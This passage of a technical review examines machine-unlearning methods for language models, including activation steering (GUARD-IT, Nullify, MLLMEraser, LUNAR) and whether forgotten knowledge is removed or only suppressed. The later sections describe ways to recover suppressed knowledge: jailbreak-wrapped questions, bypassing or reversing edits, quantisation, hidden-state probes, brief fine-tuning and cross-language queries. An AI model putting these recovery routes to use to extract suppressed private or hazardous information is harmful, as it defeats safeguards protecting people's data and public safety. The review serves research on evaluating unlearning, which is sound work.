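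The encoder also converts each incoming question into a vector. If its cosine similarity to every cluster centre is below 0.55, the language model runs unmodified. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching clusters and removes the component along the retain-set average. The result, $v$, represents what is specific to the forgotten content.

GUARD-IT then rescales $v$ and steers the activation $a$ away from it:

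$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\frac{\rho_f+\rho_r}{2}, \qquad a' = (a-\alpha\hat v)\cdot\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert a-\alpha\hat v\rVert}.$$

Here $\rho_f$ and $\rho_r$ are the average lengths of activations on the matching clusters and on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The last factor restores the activation's original length, so only its direction changes. Turani and colleagues include it because changes in length can destabilise later layers.

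Suppose the activation is $a = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat v = (0, 5)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, subtracting $\alpha \hat v = (0, 1)$ gives $(3, 3)$, and restoring the original length gives about $(3.54, 3.54)$. This turns the activation about 8 degrees away from the forgotten content.

An activation of average length can turn by at most $\arcsin\alpha$, which is about 12 degrees for $\alpha = 0.2$. Llama models needed an $\alpha$ of 0.2 or 0.3, but Gemma 4 needed 0.5 and Qwen 3.5 needed 1.0, which allow turns of up to 30 and 90 degrees respectively. Turani and colleagues attribute this to differences in the scale of activations. This explanation is puzzling because rescaling $v$ is meant to remove such differences.

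The steered layer is a quarter of the way through the network, earlier than in LUNAR. Turani and colleagues suggest that the network encodes facts about a particular person in earlier layers than the more abstract properties that control behaviour, and that steering early leaves more layers to turn the change into coherent text.

#### What the steered model writes

GUARD-IT does not steer activations towards a refusal-like region, so a steered model may still answer instead of refusing. For example, the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti has a florist father and a game developer mother. When asked how their jobs influenced him, the steered 1B model replied that they had shaped his worldview, but named neither job. The 3B model said his father was a chef and his mother a florist. The 8B model gave both jobs correctly, so the steering had failed.

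The invented chef is acceptable under the retraining standard but not under the ignorance standard.

#### Results on TOFU

The table compares GUARD-IT with the best competitor that remained coherent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of general usefulness and the memorisation score, which is higher when the model has forgotten more. Fluency is the average probability, according to an automatic classifier, that an answer about a forgotten author is not gibberish. All the listed competitors train the weights.

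| Llama model | Authors forgotten | GUARD-IT: combined / fluency | Best competitor: combined / fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 | 0.64 / 0.80 | PDU: 0.58 / 0.79 |
| 3B | 2 | 0.66 / 0.84 | CEU: 0.62 / 0.84 |
| 8B | 2 | 0.58 / 0.82 | CEU: 0.62 / 0.70 |
| 1B | 10 | 0.62 / 0.81 | WGA: 0.61 / 0.71 |
| 3B | 10 | 0.61 / 0.83 | UNDIAL: 0.64 / 0.84 |
| 8B | 10 | 0.58 / 0.83 | SimNPO: 0.65 / 0.58 |

GUARD-IT leads in three of the six cases, including both on the smallest model. For ten authors on the 8B model, UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, beats it on every measure in this comparison: forgetting (0.60 against 0.53), general usefulness (0.68 against 0.64) and, slightly, fluency.

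Turani and colleagues emphasise consistency instead. They report that only GUARD-IT suppresses memorised answers in all six cases without ruining the model. In their tests, UNDIAL barely made the 3B model forget two authors, with a memorisation score of 0.08.

Shorter training may explain that failure. UNDIAL was trained for 5 epochs on the 3B model, but for 10 when forgetting the same two authors on the 1B and 8B models, where it scored 0.48 and 0.49. DPO and two methods with a KL penalty were also trained for 5 epochs on the 3B model and 10 on the others, and they too forgot least on the 3B model. Plain NPO and SimNPO were trained for 10 epochs on all three models and did not forget less on the 3B model than on the other two. Longer training might therefore have removed the main evidence that UNDIAL's forgetting is unreliable.

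GUARD-IT passes the forget-quality test at all three model sizes when forgetting two authors, with values between 0.63 and 0.92, but fails when forgetting ten, with values between 0.001 and 0.009. NPO passes for ten authors on the 1B model, with a value of 0.14, but it lowers the model's general usefulness to 0.45, while GUARD-IT keeps it at the original 0.60.

Acting on activations seems to matter. Two run-time methods that only add text to the prompt had memorisation scores of at most 0.09, hardly better than no unlearning. A third, which corrupts the numerical representation of the prompt, reached at most 0.26.

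#### How well the gate separates questions

The gate preserves general usefulness. Usefulness stayed at 0.60 at every layer and strength that Turani and colleagues tried on the 1B model, because the strength affected only questions that the gate had selected.

The threshold of 0.55 was set to separate the forget set from ordinary web text, which is easy. Questions about retained TOFU authors are harder to separate because they resemble those about the forgotten authors. Their similarity to the nearest cluster was most often around 0.42, but some exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 0.3 or lower, the gate selected many retained questions, and the damage returned.

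When Turani and colleagues wrapped questions about ten forgotten authors in jailbreak prompts, the gate missed 26% of the questions, up from 14%. Paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference.

BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, worked as well as the encoder, so the gate needs little more than a match of topic or name. This suits TOFU, where the authors are unconnected, but PISTOL would be a harder test. A question about a retained contract can name a company from the forgotten contract and otherwise use almost the same words as a question about the forgotten one, so a gate based on topic would probably select both questions.

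Broad subjects are easier to separate this way. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, while MMLU fell by less than one point. The published result for RMU is 28.2%, with a loss of 1.4 points on MMLU.

On the news articles from MUSE, GUARD-IT matched the retrained model on usefulness and word-for-word reproduction. But it removed far more knowledge of the articles than retraining did, scoring 0.7 compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, which can evidently answer many of the questions using knowledge from other sources.

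### Nullify: a projector in place of the gate

Nullify has no external encoder. It takes the activation of the question's last token, $h$, at each of ten layers in Llama 2 7B, and uses it to compute a single correction for that layer:

$$a_t' = a_t + \alpha M h \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ of the prompt.}$$

The matrix $M$ should map $h$ to zero for a retained question and to the vector $r$ for a forgotten one. The vector $r$ points towards the memorised answer, so $\alpha$ is negative. Nullify applies the steering only to the question's tokens, and it affects the reply because the new tokens attend to them.

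#### Removing what retained questions have in common

Zhai and colleagues first build a projector, a matrix that removes a vector's components along some directions and leaves the rest unchanged. They put the last-token activations of all retained questions into the columns of a matrix $H_r$ and compute the eigenvectors of $H_rH_r^\top$. Retained activations have large components along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and no component along those with eigenvalue zero, which span the null space.

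The projector keeps a fraction $p$ of the directions, those with the smallest eigenvalues. If $\hat V$ has these eigenvectors as its columns, the projector is

$$P = \hat V\hat V^\top.$$

The second step is a regression. Let the columns of $H_f$ be the activations of the forget-set questions, and let $\tilde H = PH_f$ be what remains of them after projection. Nullify looks for the matrix that maps every column of $\tilde H$ to $r$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large entries. Zhai and colleagues give the solution as a product of large matrices. But every forgotten question has the same target, so their solution simplifies to

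$$M = r\,w^\top, \qquad w = \big(\tilde H\tilde H^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\tilde H\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The correction is therefore $\alpha\,(w\cdot h)\,r$.

This has the same structure as LUNAR's edit, a linear detector multiplied by a fixed vector. At any one layer, only the size and sign of the correction vary, and it always moves activations along the same line, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as adapted to each prompt. The simplification also saves memory, since in Llama 2 7B $M$ has about 16.8 million entries per layer, while $w$ and $r$ together have 8,192.

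The two detectors treat retained questions differently. LUNAR's training penalises nonzero scores on retained tokens, but it can still allow some if they improve forgetting. Nullify removes the main directions of the retained activations before it fits the detector, so the detector cannot use those directions.

#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose two retained questions have the activations $(4, 0.2)$ and $(4, -0.2)$, and a forgotten one has $(4, 2)$. Then

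$$H_rH_r^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the projector keeps only the second of the two directions, because its eigenvalue is smaller. The forgotten question's activation, $(4, 2)$, projects to $(0, 2)$. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the detector is $w = (0, 0.5)$, which gives the forgotten question a score of 1. With $r = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = -1$, the original activation moves from $(4, 2)$ to $(3, 1)$.

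The first retained question has a score of 0.1, so its activation moves by a tenth of the full shift, to $(3.9, 0.1)$. The second has a score of −0.1, so its activation moves slightly in the opposite direction. A retained question outside the sample with the activation $(4, 1)$ would receive half of the full shift.

#### What the guarantee covers

Zhai and colleagues call Nullify "guarantee-backed" because its correction is zero on retained questions by construction. This would be true if the projector kept only directions with an eigenvalue of zero. The correction would then be zero at every layer, and the model's reply would not change.

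In practice, the projector keeps a fixed share of directions, whatever their eigenvalues. The squared length of everything that remains of the retained activations equals the sum of the kept eigenvalues:

$$\lVert PH_r\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} \lambda_i.$$

In the example, this sum is 0.08. In Llama 2 7B, activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the standard setting of $p = 0.75$ keeps 3,072 of them. TOFU has 3,800 retained questions when ten authors are forgotten. If their activations are linearly independent, the true null space has at most 296 dimensions, so over 90% of the directions that Nullify uses overlap with the activations of retained questions.

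The size of the remainder depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, and Zhai and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues. For a question outside the sample, there is no bound on the remainder. Such a question will be safe only if its activation lies mostly in the directions that the projector deletes.

The results confirm that the correction is small but not zero. With ten authors forgotten, ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.86. On Qwen3 8B, with twenty authors forgotten, ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell from 0.999 to 0.801. The retained questions in this test are among those used to build the projector, so the guarantee should cover them.

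#### Results and sensitivity

Nullify still retains knowledge much better than LUNAR, which had a ROUGE-L of 0.69 on the retained authors in the same study. On the forgotten authors, Nullify scored 0.38, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.39. SimNPO had a slightly higher forget quality for ten authors (0.99 against 0.96), but its ROUGE-L on the retained authors was only 0.54.

On the news articles from MUSE, Nullify lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles from 0.63 to 0.27, a little below the retrained model's 0.33. The score for knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

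The projector is essential to these results. Without it, the best setting had a forget quality of 0.27 and a general usefulness of 0.36. The exact share of directions that the projector keeps seems to matter less:

| Share kept, $p$ | Forget quality | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.793 | 0.624 |
| 0.60 | 0.394 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.965 | 0.622 |
| 0.85 | 0.713 | 0.613 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.614 |

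Zhai and colleagues cite the nearly constant usefulness score as direct evidence for their guarantee. But this summary score understates losses here, as it did for LUNAR. On Qwen3 8B it fell only from 0.603 to 0.574, while ROUGE-L on the retained authors dropped by a fifth.

The penalty $\lambda$ also affects retention. With the same projector but $\lambda = 0.3$ instead of 10, usefulness was 0.556 and forget quality was zero. A small penalty allows large detector weights on directions in which the activations for forgotten questions have only small components, and these weights can magnify whatever remains of the retained activations.

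Forget quality has no clear trend in the table, but that may not be a problem, because it is a p-value. If the steered and retrained models had the same distribution, it would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values of 0.39 and 0.97 both pass the test, and 0.97 is not much better evidence of forgetting. The standard setting is simply the one with the highest forget quality in this search.

### MLLMEraser: the same map for images and text

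MLLMEraser, which predates Nullify, also combines a null-space projector with a regression. Ding and colleagues use it on models that answer questions about pictures of people. Their vector steers the model towards refusal. They also give every forgotten question the same target, so their map reduces to a detector times a vector. Their formula keeps only directions with an eigenvalue of zero, which is stricter than Nullify's rule.

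They compared this selective steering with adding the vector to every input. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Questions about | Before | MLLMEraser | Vector added to every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people | 67.2% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Forgotten people, reworded and with altered images | 68.8% | 38.4% | 7.2% |
| Retained fictional people | 66.2% | 65.9% | 13.3% |
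| Real celebrities | 78.3% | 78.3% | 4.1% |

The map protects retained knowledge almost completely, at least in this test. The result for celebrities is more impressive because they are not in the retain set of fictional people.

The second row shows a weakness on altered questions, where accuracy was twice as high as on the originals. The vector suppressed those answers very well when added to every input, so the problem is the detector, which gives many altered questions too low a score. LLaVA 1.5 7B showed the same weakness, with an accuracy of 11.2% on the original questions and 25.2% on the altered ones.

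GUARD-IT had no such difficulty with paraphrases, probably because its encoder was trained on a large amount of other text, where it learned that differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. The detectors in Nullify and MLLMEraser learn only from the forget and retain sets.

### Choosing between the two routes

#### Computing cost

Run-time methods take much less time and memory than methods that train all the weights, but not much less than LUNAR. Zhai and colleagues measured a full run, including evaluation, for ten TOFU authors on Llama 2 7B. NPO took 58 minutes and 79 gigabytes of memory, LUNAR 6.3 minutes and 16 gigabytes, and Nullify 5.2 minutes and 14 gigabytes.

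GUARD-IT took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes to prepare. For forgetting ten authors on the 8B model, it was eight times faster than the median training method. For forgetting two authors, Turani and colleagues measured it as slightly slower than the median on the 1B model (1.3 minutes against 1.1) and the 3B model (2.2 against 2.0), though they claim it was faster on both.

After training, LUNAR adds no time to each answer. The methods that apply the shift at run time add very little; Ding and colleagues measured about one extra second for every ten questions. However, these methods require software that can change activations while the model runs.

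#### Undoing a deletion

A developer can switch off a run-time method at once, or change its strength without preparing it again. LUNAR edits the weights, but a developer can undo the edit by keeping the original matrix and putting it back. Turani and colleagues write that no method that edits weights lets a developer inspect, adjust or revert a single request, which is therefore too strong for LUNAR. To revert one of several requests, the developer could save the change made for each and subtract the one to be reverted. This should work approximately, because changes to the same matrix add up.

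Easy reversal has a privacy drawback, because GUARD-IT works only while the developer stores vectors derived from the forgotten texts. Turani and colleagues warn that these vectors need protection. Somebody who asks a company to delete their data may not be satisfied if the company has to keep a numerical summary of it indefinitely. With LUNAR, the developer can delete the forget set once training ends.

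#### Later requests

LUNAR's retention got worse on four of five models after a second unlearning request. GUARD-IT seems to avoid this accumulated damage because it goes back to the unmodified model each time and recomputes its clusters from all the texts forgotten so far. Turani and colleagues split the questions about ten authors into ten parts and removed the parts one after another. GUARD-IT's combined score on the 1B model was 0.62 after rounds six, eight and ten. Half of the 16 runs with training methods ended with a score of zero.

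But the constant score is suspicious. It covers all ten parts, so it should have been lower after round six, when the model should still have been able to answer questions from the last four. GUARD-IT had evidently suppressed those answers already. This would be expected if each part contained questions about every author, because the gate would detect all the authors early on. If each part covered a different author, the gate suppressed answers about authors before their removal was requested. In either case, the experiment does not show that GUARD-IT can suppress answers about one person while the model still answers questions about the next.

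Nullify must also be prepared again for each new request, because both $w$ and $r$ depend on the forget set. This took about three minutes in the timed run. Changing the strength requires only another evaluation, but Zhai and colleagues are wrong to say the same of a new request.

#### Quantisation

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this can undo unlearning. If weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, an edit from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both become 0.5, but an edit from 0.52 to 0.62 survives. LUNAR's large change to a single matrix should therefore survive rounding better than small changes spread over many weights.

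GUARD-IT avoids the problem by computing its vectors from the quantised model. Its combined scores with 4-bit and 8-bit weights differed by at most 0.01 in five of six settings. The exception was the two-author setting on the 1B model, where the score was 0.58 with 4 bits and 0.65 with 8.

#### Releasing the weights

Run-time steering offers no protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can run the model without the steering. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend GUARD-IT only for models that stay on the developer's own servers, as a complement to methods that change the weights. Zhai and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who can inspect or disable the steering.

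A developer who wants to publish a model can use steering to define target activations and then train the weights to produce them. LUNAR does this by training the down-projection to output $a + r$. The shift is then part of an ordinary matrix, so a user who downloads the edited model has no separate component to remove. To undo the shift, the user would need a copy of the original matrix or some way to counteract it.

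## Is the knowledge removed or suppressed?

Removing knowledge leaves no usable trace of it in the model, while suppressing it only stops it from reaching the output. LUNAR edits a single matrix, which holds less than 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B. When the edited model reads a question about a forgotten contract, the layers before the edit compute exactly what they did before unlearning, so they still encode whatever they did about the contract. This suggests that LUNAR suppresses knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge could be recovered.

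### What the unchanged layers imply

The early layers do not necessarily contain the answer. Even a model retrained without data about the companies represents their names when it reads a question that mentions them. Whether the early layers also contain the answer depends on where the original model adds the date or the address.

If the answer is already in the residual stream before the edited layer, it stays there unchanged. If later layers add the answer, their weights are intact, but their input has shifted, so they may no longer produce it. If the edited layer used to add the answer, its old output is still part of the new one, because LUNAR only adds a multiple of the unlearning vector. In Kim and colleagues' copying experiment, the layer that determined the next token varied widely, so a forgotten contract probably involves a mixture of these cases.

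Shen and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the forgotten answers inside the edited Llama 2 model. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token, and applies it at an intermediate layer. At layer 18, just before the edit, the most likely tokens were unrelated to the answer, and none had a probability above 4.3%. Layer 19 was similar. At the last layer, the most likely token was "I", at 16%, which fits the start of an apology. They conclude that the forgotten information is not recoverable just before or just after the edit.

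The result at layer 18 cannot support this conclusion. The activations there are identical to those of the original model, which had learned the contract, so the logit lens would have produced the same unrelated tokens before unlearning. The lens evidently cannot recover the answers at that layer even from a model that has learned them.

### LUNAR's own robustness tests

Shen and colleagues also tried to make models edited with LUNAR give up the forgotten PISTOL answers. These are the highest forget-set scores among the five models:

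| Test | Highest ROUGE-1 on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0.183 |
| Bypassing the edited layers | 0.180 |
| Reversing the shift | 0.160 |
| Storing the weights with 4 bits | 0.167 |
| Paraphrasing the questions | 0.036 |

The retrained models score between 0.261 and 0.383 on the same questions by guessing, so none of these scores is a sign of recovered knowledge.

The paraphrase result is the most useful of them. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the edited models still revealed almost none of the forgotten data. LUNAR's detector therefore responds to wordings it was not trained on, at least when the questions concern the same contract.

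Quantisation to 4 bits raised the score from 0.007 to 0.167 on Llama 2 and from 0.070 to 0.123 on Llama 3. It made no difference on Gemma and lowered the score to zero on both Qwen models. Earlier research found that after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, quantisation can increase the forgotten knowledge a model shows by up to four times. LUNAR seems more robust to quantisation, as one would expect from a large change to one matrix.

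The bypass test is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues ran it on models they had edited at several layers (three for Llama 2), so it doesn't show how the usual single-layer version would perform. The paper prints the replies of Llama 2 and Gemma to all 20 questions, and each model got one right. Many of the other replies aren't even plausible guesses. Llama 2 named "1982" as the jurisdiction whose laws govern the contract, and Gemma gave a long string of ones and zeros as an address. Bypassing several layers may have damaged the models' ability to answer any question. Scores on retained questions under the same conditions would serve as a control, but the paper doesn't report them. If the models failed those questions too, the low forget-set score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

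### Protection from an imperfect fit

Shen and colleagues hypothesize that reversing the shift fails to restore the original activations because training never reaches its targets exactly. The edited layer's output for a forgotten question is $a + r + e$, where $a$ is the original activation, $r$ the unlearning vector and $e$ a small error, so subtracting $r$ leaves $a + e$. They suggest that a single fact occupies such a precise location in activation space that even a small error produces a wrong answer.

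On this account, $e$ is the only protection. If training succeeded perfectly, $e$ would be zero and reversal would restore the original activation, so the protection weakens as LUNAR gets closer to its objective. When there are fewer training tokens than input dimensions, training can usually bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A developer who trained for longer might therefore weaken the protection without noticing any change in the usual scores.

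The scores also fit the hypothesis poorly. A slightly wrong fact should still earn partial credit for shared words, yet four of the five models scored exactly 0.000 after the reversal, lower than before it and far below what guessing achieves. These scores look more like the result of refusals or unusable text than of slightly wrong answers. The earlier quantisation findings are also hard to reconcile with such fragile facts, since rounding puts small errors into every layer and the supposedly forgotten facts still came back.

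An error left over from training is a poor basis for security, because nobody chooses its size or guarantees a minimum. A later independent test recovered a large share of the forgotten answers on the same benchmark.

### Reading answers from hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model can still hold a fact it no longer expresses in its replies. They then look for such facts in unlearned models. Their experiments include RMU, which redirects activations towards noise, but not LUNAR.

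The proof concerns the model's last step, which multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to give every possible next token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. For example, a model with two possible tokens and a hidden state $(x, s)$ might compute the scores $x + s$ and $s$. Their difference is $x$, so $s$ doesn't affect the probabilities. The second coordinate could therefore encode a forgotten answer that no reply would reveal, although anyone who inspected the hidden state could read it.

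The theorem extends this to directions that the last step almost ignores. Call such a direction $v$, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much a unit step along it can change the scores, apart from a change common to all of them. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. If $S$ moves the hidden state along $v$ by an average amount $\mu_S$, on top of random variation with variance $\tau^2$, then

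$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another, and $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of how widely it varies. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the hidden state can contain any amount of information about the fact even though the next token contains none.

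This shows that a model can suppress knowledge without removing it, but not that any unlearning method has this effect. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state, whereas LUNAR edits the middle of the network and relies on the nonlinear layers above the edit.

#### The probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder, or probe, on the hidden states at each layer of an unlearned model. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's last matrix. They trained it to write out the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. Earlier work on RMU had found little using probes that only choose among four options.

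The new probes found more remaining knowledge. On TOFU, models unlearned with almost all the methods leaked more from their hidden states than from their replies. On the news articles from MUSE, the probes could still write out much of the text that the models no longer reproduced. In one example, the correct answer was the year 2005. The models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO replied 2004 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 of both models gave 2005.

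On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, RMU forgot more than NPO and SimNPO, with an accuracy of 31.2% compared with 42.5% and 41.6%. But when the probes had to write out the answers, RMU leaked substantially more than the other two. Noise in the activations may be enough to disrupt a choice among four letters without destroying the information needed to answer.

A probe can also guess correctly, because it trains on forget-set answers and may pick up their style or learn facts about an author that help with other questions about the same person. The natural control is to train the same probe on a retrained model and count as leakage only how far the unlearned model's score exceeds the retrained model's. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare with the original model but not with a retrained one, so their results show that probes can extract more than appears in the replies, but not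 exactly how much of it the model remembers.

#### Repeated questions and brief retraining

They also measured leakage without looking inside the model. The table shows entailment scores for Llama 3.2 1B on questions about the forgotten TOFU authors. The score is how often an automatic classifier judges that a reply implies the true answer. The middle column is based on 64 sampled replies, and the last column gives scores after brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set.

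| Method | One reply | 64 replies | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 |

Brief fine-tuning brought RMU's score almost back to its level before unlearning. The scores for 64 replies are high throughout, but part of every score in that column is luck, because more varied replies have more chances to include the right answer. RMU's score there is higher than the original model's, even though unlearning cannot have taught the model new facts about these authors.

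#### Training against the probes

PARS, in the last row, is the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. It trains the model and a set of probes against each other. The probes learn to extract the forgotten text from several layers, and the model learns to make their task harder:

$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

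$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the total loss of the best probes $\phi^*$ on the $|L_p|$ chosen layers. It has a minus sign because the model is trained to make the probes fail.

The gains are real but smaller than the paper claims. It claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but its results show an entailment score of 13.0, not zero. It also claims an 82.7% reduction in the score for 64 replies, but that score falls from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13%. On the news articles, the paper claims that after brief fine-tuning, PARS leaves 61% less word-for-word reproduction and 19% less knowledge than SAM, a variant of NPO hardened against retraining. The published scores give differences of 35% and 10%.

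PARS took two hours longer than NPO on each benchmark and needed up to 50% more memory. It also has to change the layers that the probes read, so applying it to the layers below LUNAR's edit would mean giving up the single-matrix design that keeps LUNAR's compute low.

### Forgetting in one language

If unlearning removed a fact, the fact should be gone in every language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by translating TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on TOFU's fictional authors in one language, made them forget two of those authors in the same or another language, and then asked about the two in all five languages. They mainly used DPO to train the models to answer "I don't know", but also tried gradient ascent and NPO. They did not test LUNAR or any other redirection method.

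Forgetting often stayed within one language. A Qwen model that had learned about the two authors in English scored 93 on English questions about them. Unlearning in English lowered the score by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by only 17 and in Chinese by 7.

In another case, unlearning did carry over between languages. A model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues infer that the languages share an internal representation of the facts, and that the model often finds the answer but fails to put it into words. In a further test that supports this, the English-trained model's score on German questions rose by 61 points when they told it to reply in English.

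They then compared activations before and after unlearning. The activations stayed closely aligned in the early and middle layers and changed mostly in the later ones. This suggests that the model still retrieves the same facts but does not prove it, because even unrelated questions have similar activations on this measure. In a second analysis, activations for Chinese questions shifted clearly as early as layer 10, but they did not return to those of a model that had never learned about the authors.

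The last experiment is the most direct evidence of suppression. Xiang and colleagues made a copy of the model forget different authors and measured the resulting average change in activations. When they subtracted that change from the activations of the model that had forgotten the original two authors, about 50% of the lost knowledge came back on Qwen and 90% on Gemma. They had measured the change using English questions about other people, so it cannot have supplied the answers, which must still have been in the model.

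This is more a diagnosis than a practical attack, because computing the direction requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The researchers also tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions, so the 50% and 90% figures are upper estimates. Random directions also recovered a little, but much less.

Translation might be less of a problem for LUNAR than for DPO. If the middle layers represent a question in much the same way in every language, a detector in those layers could also respond to a translated question. Shen and colleagues do not report any tests in other languages.

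### Detecting knowledge without an attack

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a way to measure whether knowledge remains using only the model's activations, so that a developer doesn't have to try every possible attack. They take a question about a subject, replace the name to make an anonymised version, and subtract the anonymised version's activation from the original's. The difference should represent what the model associates with the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

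One of their measures averages the difference vectors in batches, scales each average to length 1, and takes the mean squared distance between them. If two of these scaled vectors have cosine similarity $c$, their squared distance is $2 - 2c$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

In ten chat models, questions about Harry Potter gave much lower values, by 1.2 on average, than questions about the TOFU authors, whom none of the models knew. But the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Questions about five well-known authors might also produce scattered differences, so some of the gap may come from the number of subjects.

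#### After unlearning

Peleg and colleagues then planned 54 conditions, combining three models, three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) and six treatments. The treatments were no unlearning, gradient ascent, DPO, NPO with and without a KL penalty, and RMU, which was again the only redirection method. They tried to recover the knowledge in several ways and compared the results with the geometry. About 45 unlearning runs were complete enough to use.

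The correlations were moderate, and their sign depended on how the researchers tried to recover the knowledge:

| Way of recovering knowledge | Correlation with a measure of scatter |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −0.51 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | +0.45 |
| Steering activations | +0.48 |

The three rows use different measures of scatter. More scatter was associated with less recovery through examples in the prompt but more recovery through the other two routes. No measure reliably predicted whether an attacker could tell which texts the model had trained on. A developer therefore could not treat a single value as a sign of safety. Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered activations offer more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this.

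Gradient ascent lowered Llama 3 8B's ROUGE-L on the forgotten subject to 0.000, but the model's internal geometry hardly changed, so by this measure the knowledge was still organised as before. However, gradient ascent was also the only method that consistently reduced recovery by steering to near chance on all three models. Intact geometry therefore does not mean that a given attack will succeed.

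#### A difficulty with redirection

The measure could be misleading for a model edited with LUNAR. Suppose the detector responds to a question that names the forgotten company but not to the anonymised version. Only the activation for the named question then contains the unlearning vector, so the same vector $r$ is added to every difference. If two differences were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, adding $r = (3, 3)$ would turn them into $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$. Their cosine similarity would rise from 0 to 0.96, and the squared distance between their directions would fall from 2 to 0.08. The redirection alone would make the model appear to know the subject well.

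Measuring before the edited layer avoids this problem but gives the same value as before unlearning. For LUNAR, comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, using the same probes and recovery attempts on both, would be more informative.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough when users reach a model only through an interface and cannot change its weights or activations, provided the model keeps declining to answer however they ask. Shen and colleagues recommend editing a single layer in this situation. Their paraphrase test supports the advice, but they report no test of asking the same question many times. One leak in a thousand attempts may be tolerable for the terms of an old contract, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen.

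Customers who can fine-tune the model have much more power to recover forgotten data. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments, NPO reduced the score for word-for-word reproduction of news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. With PARS, which they designed to resist such fine-tuning, the score still rose from 0.9 to 26.8.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the model and read or change its activations, so suppression is not enough if the knowledge is dangerous or private. If developers expect users to bypass the edited layer, Shen and colleagues advise editing several layers instead. This may make the edits harder to bypass, but it leaves the knowledge in the layers below the first edit.

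A legal duty to erase data may apply even if no user ever extracts any. Xiang and colleagues write that rules such as the "right to be forgotten" require developers to remove personal information from language models. If the law does require removal, a model that still encodes the information does not comply, even if it declines to answer. Reliable suppression might be enough if the law only forbids disclosure. Which reading applies is a question for lawyers and regulators, but a developer who relies on LUNAR should not tell a person that the model no longer contains their data.
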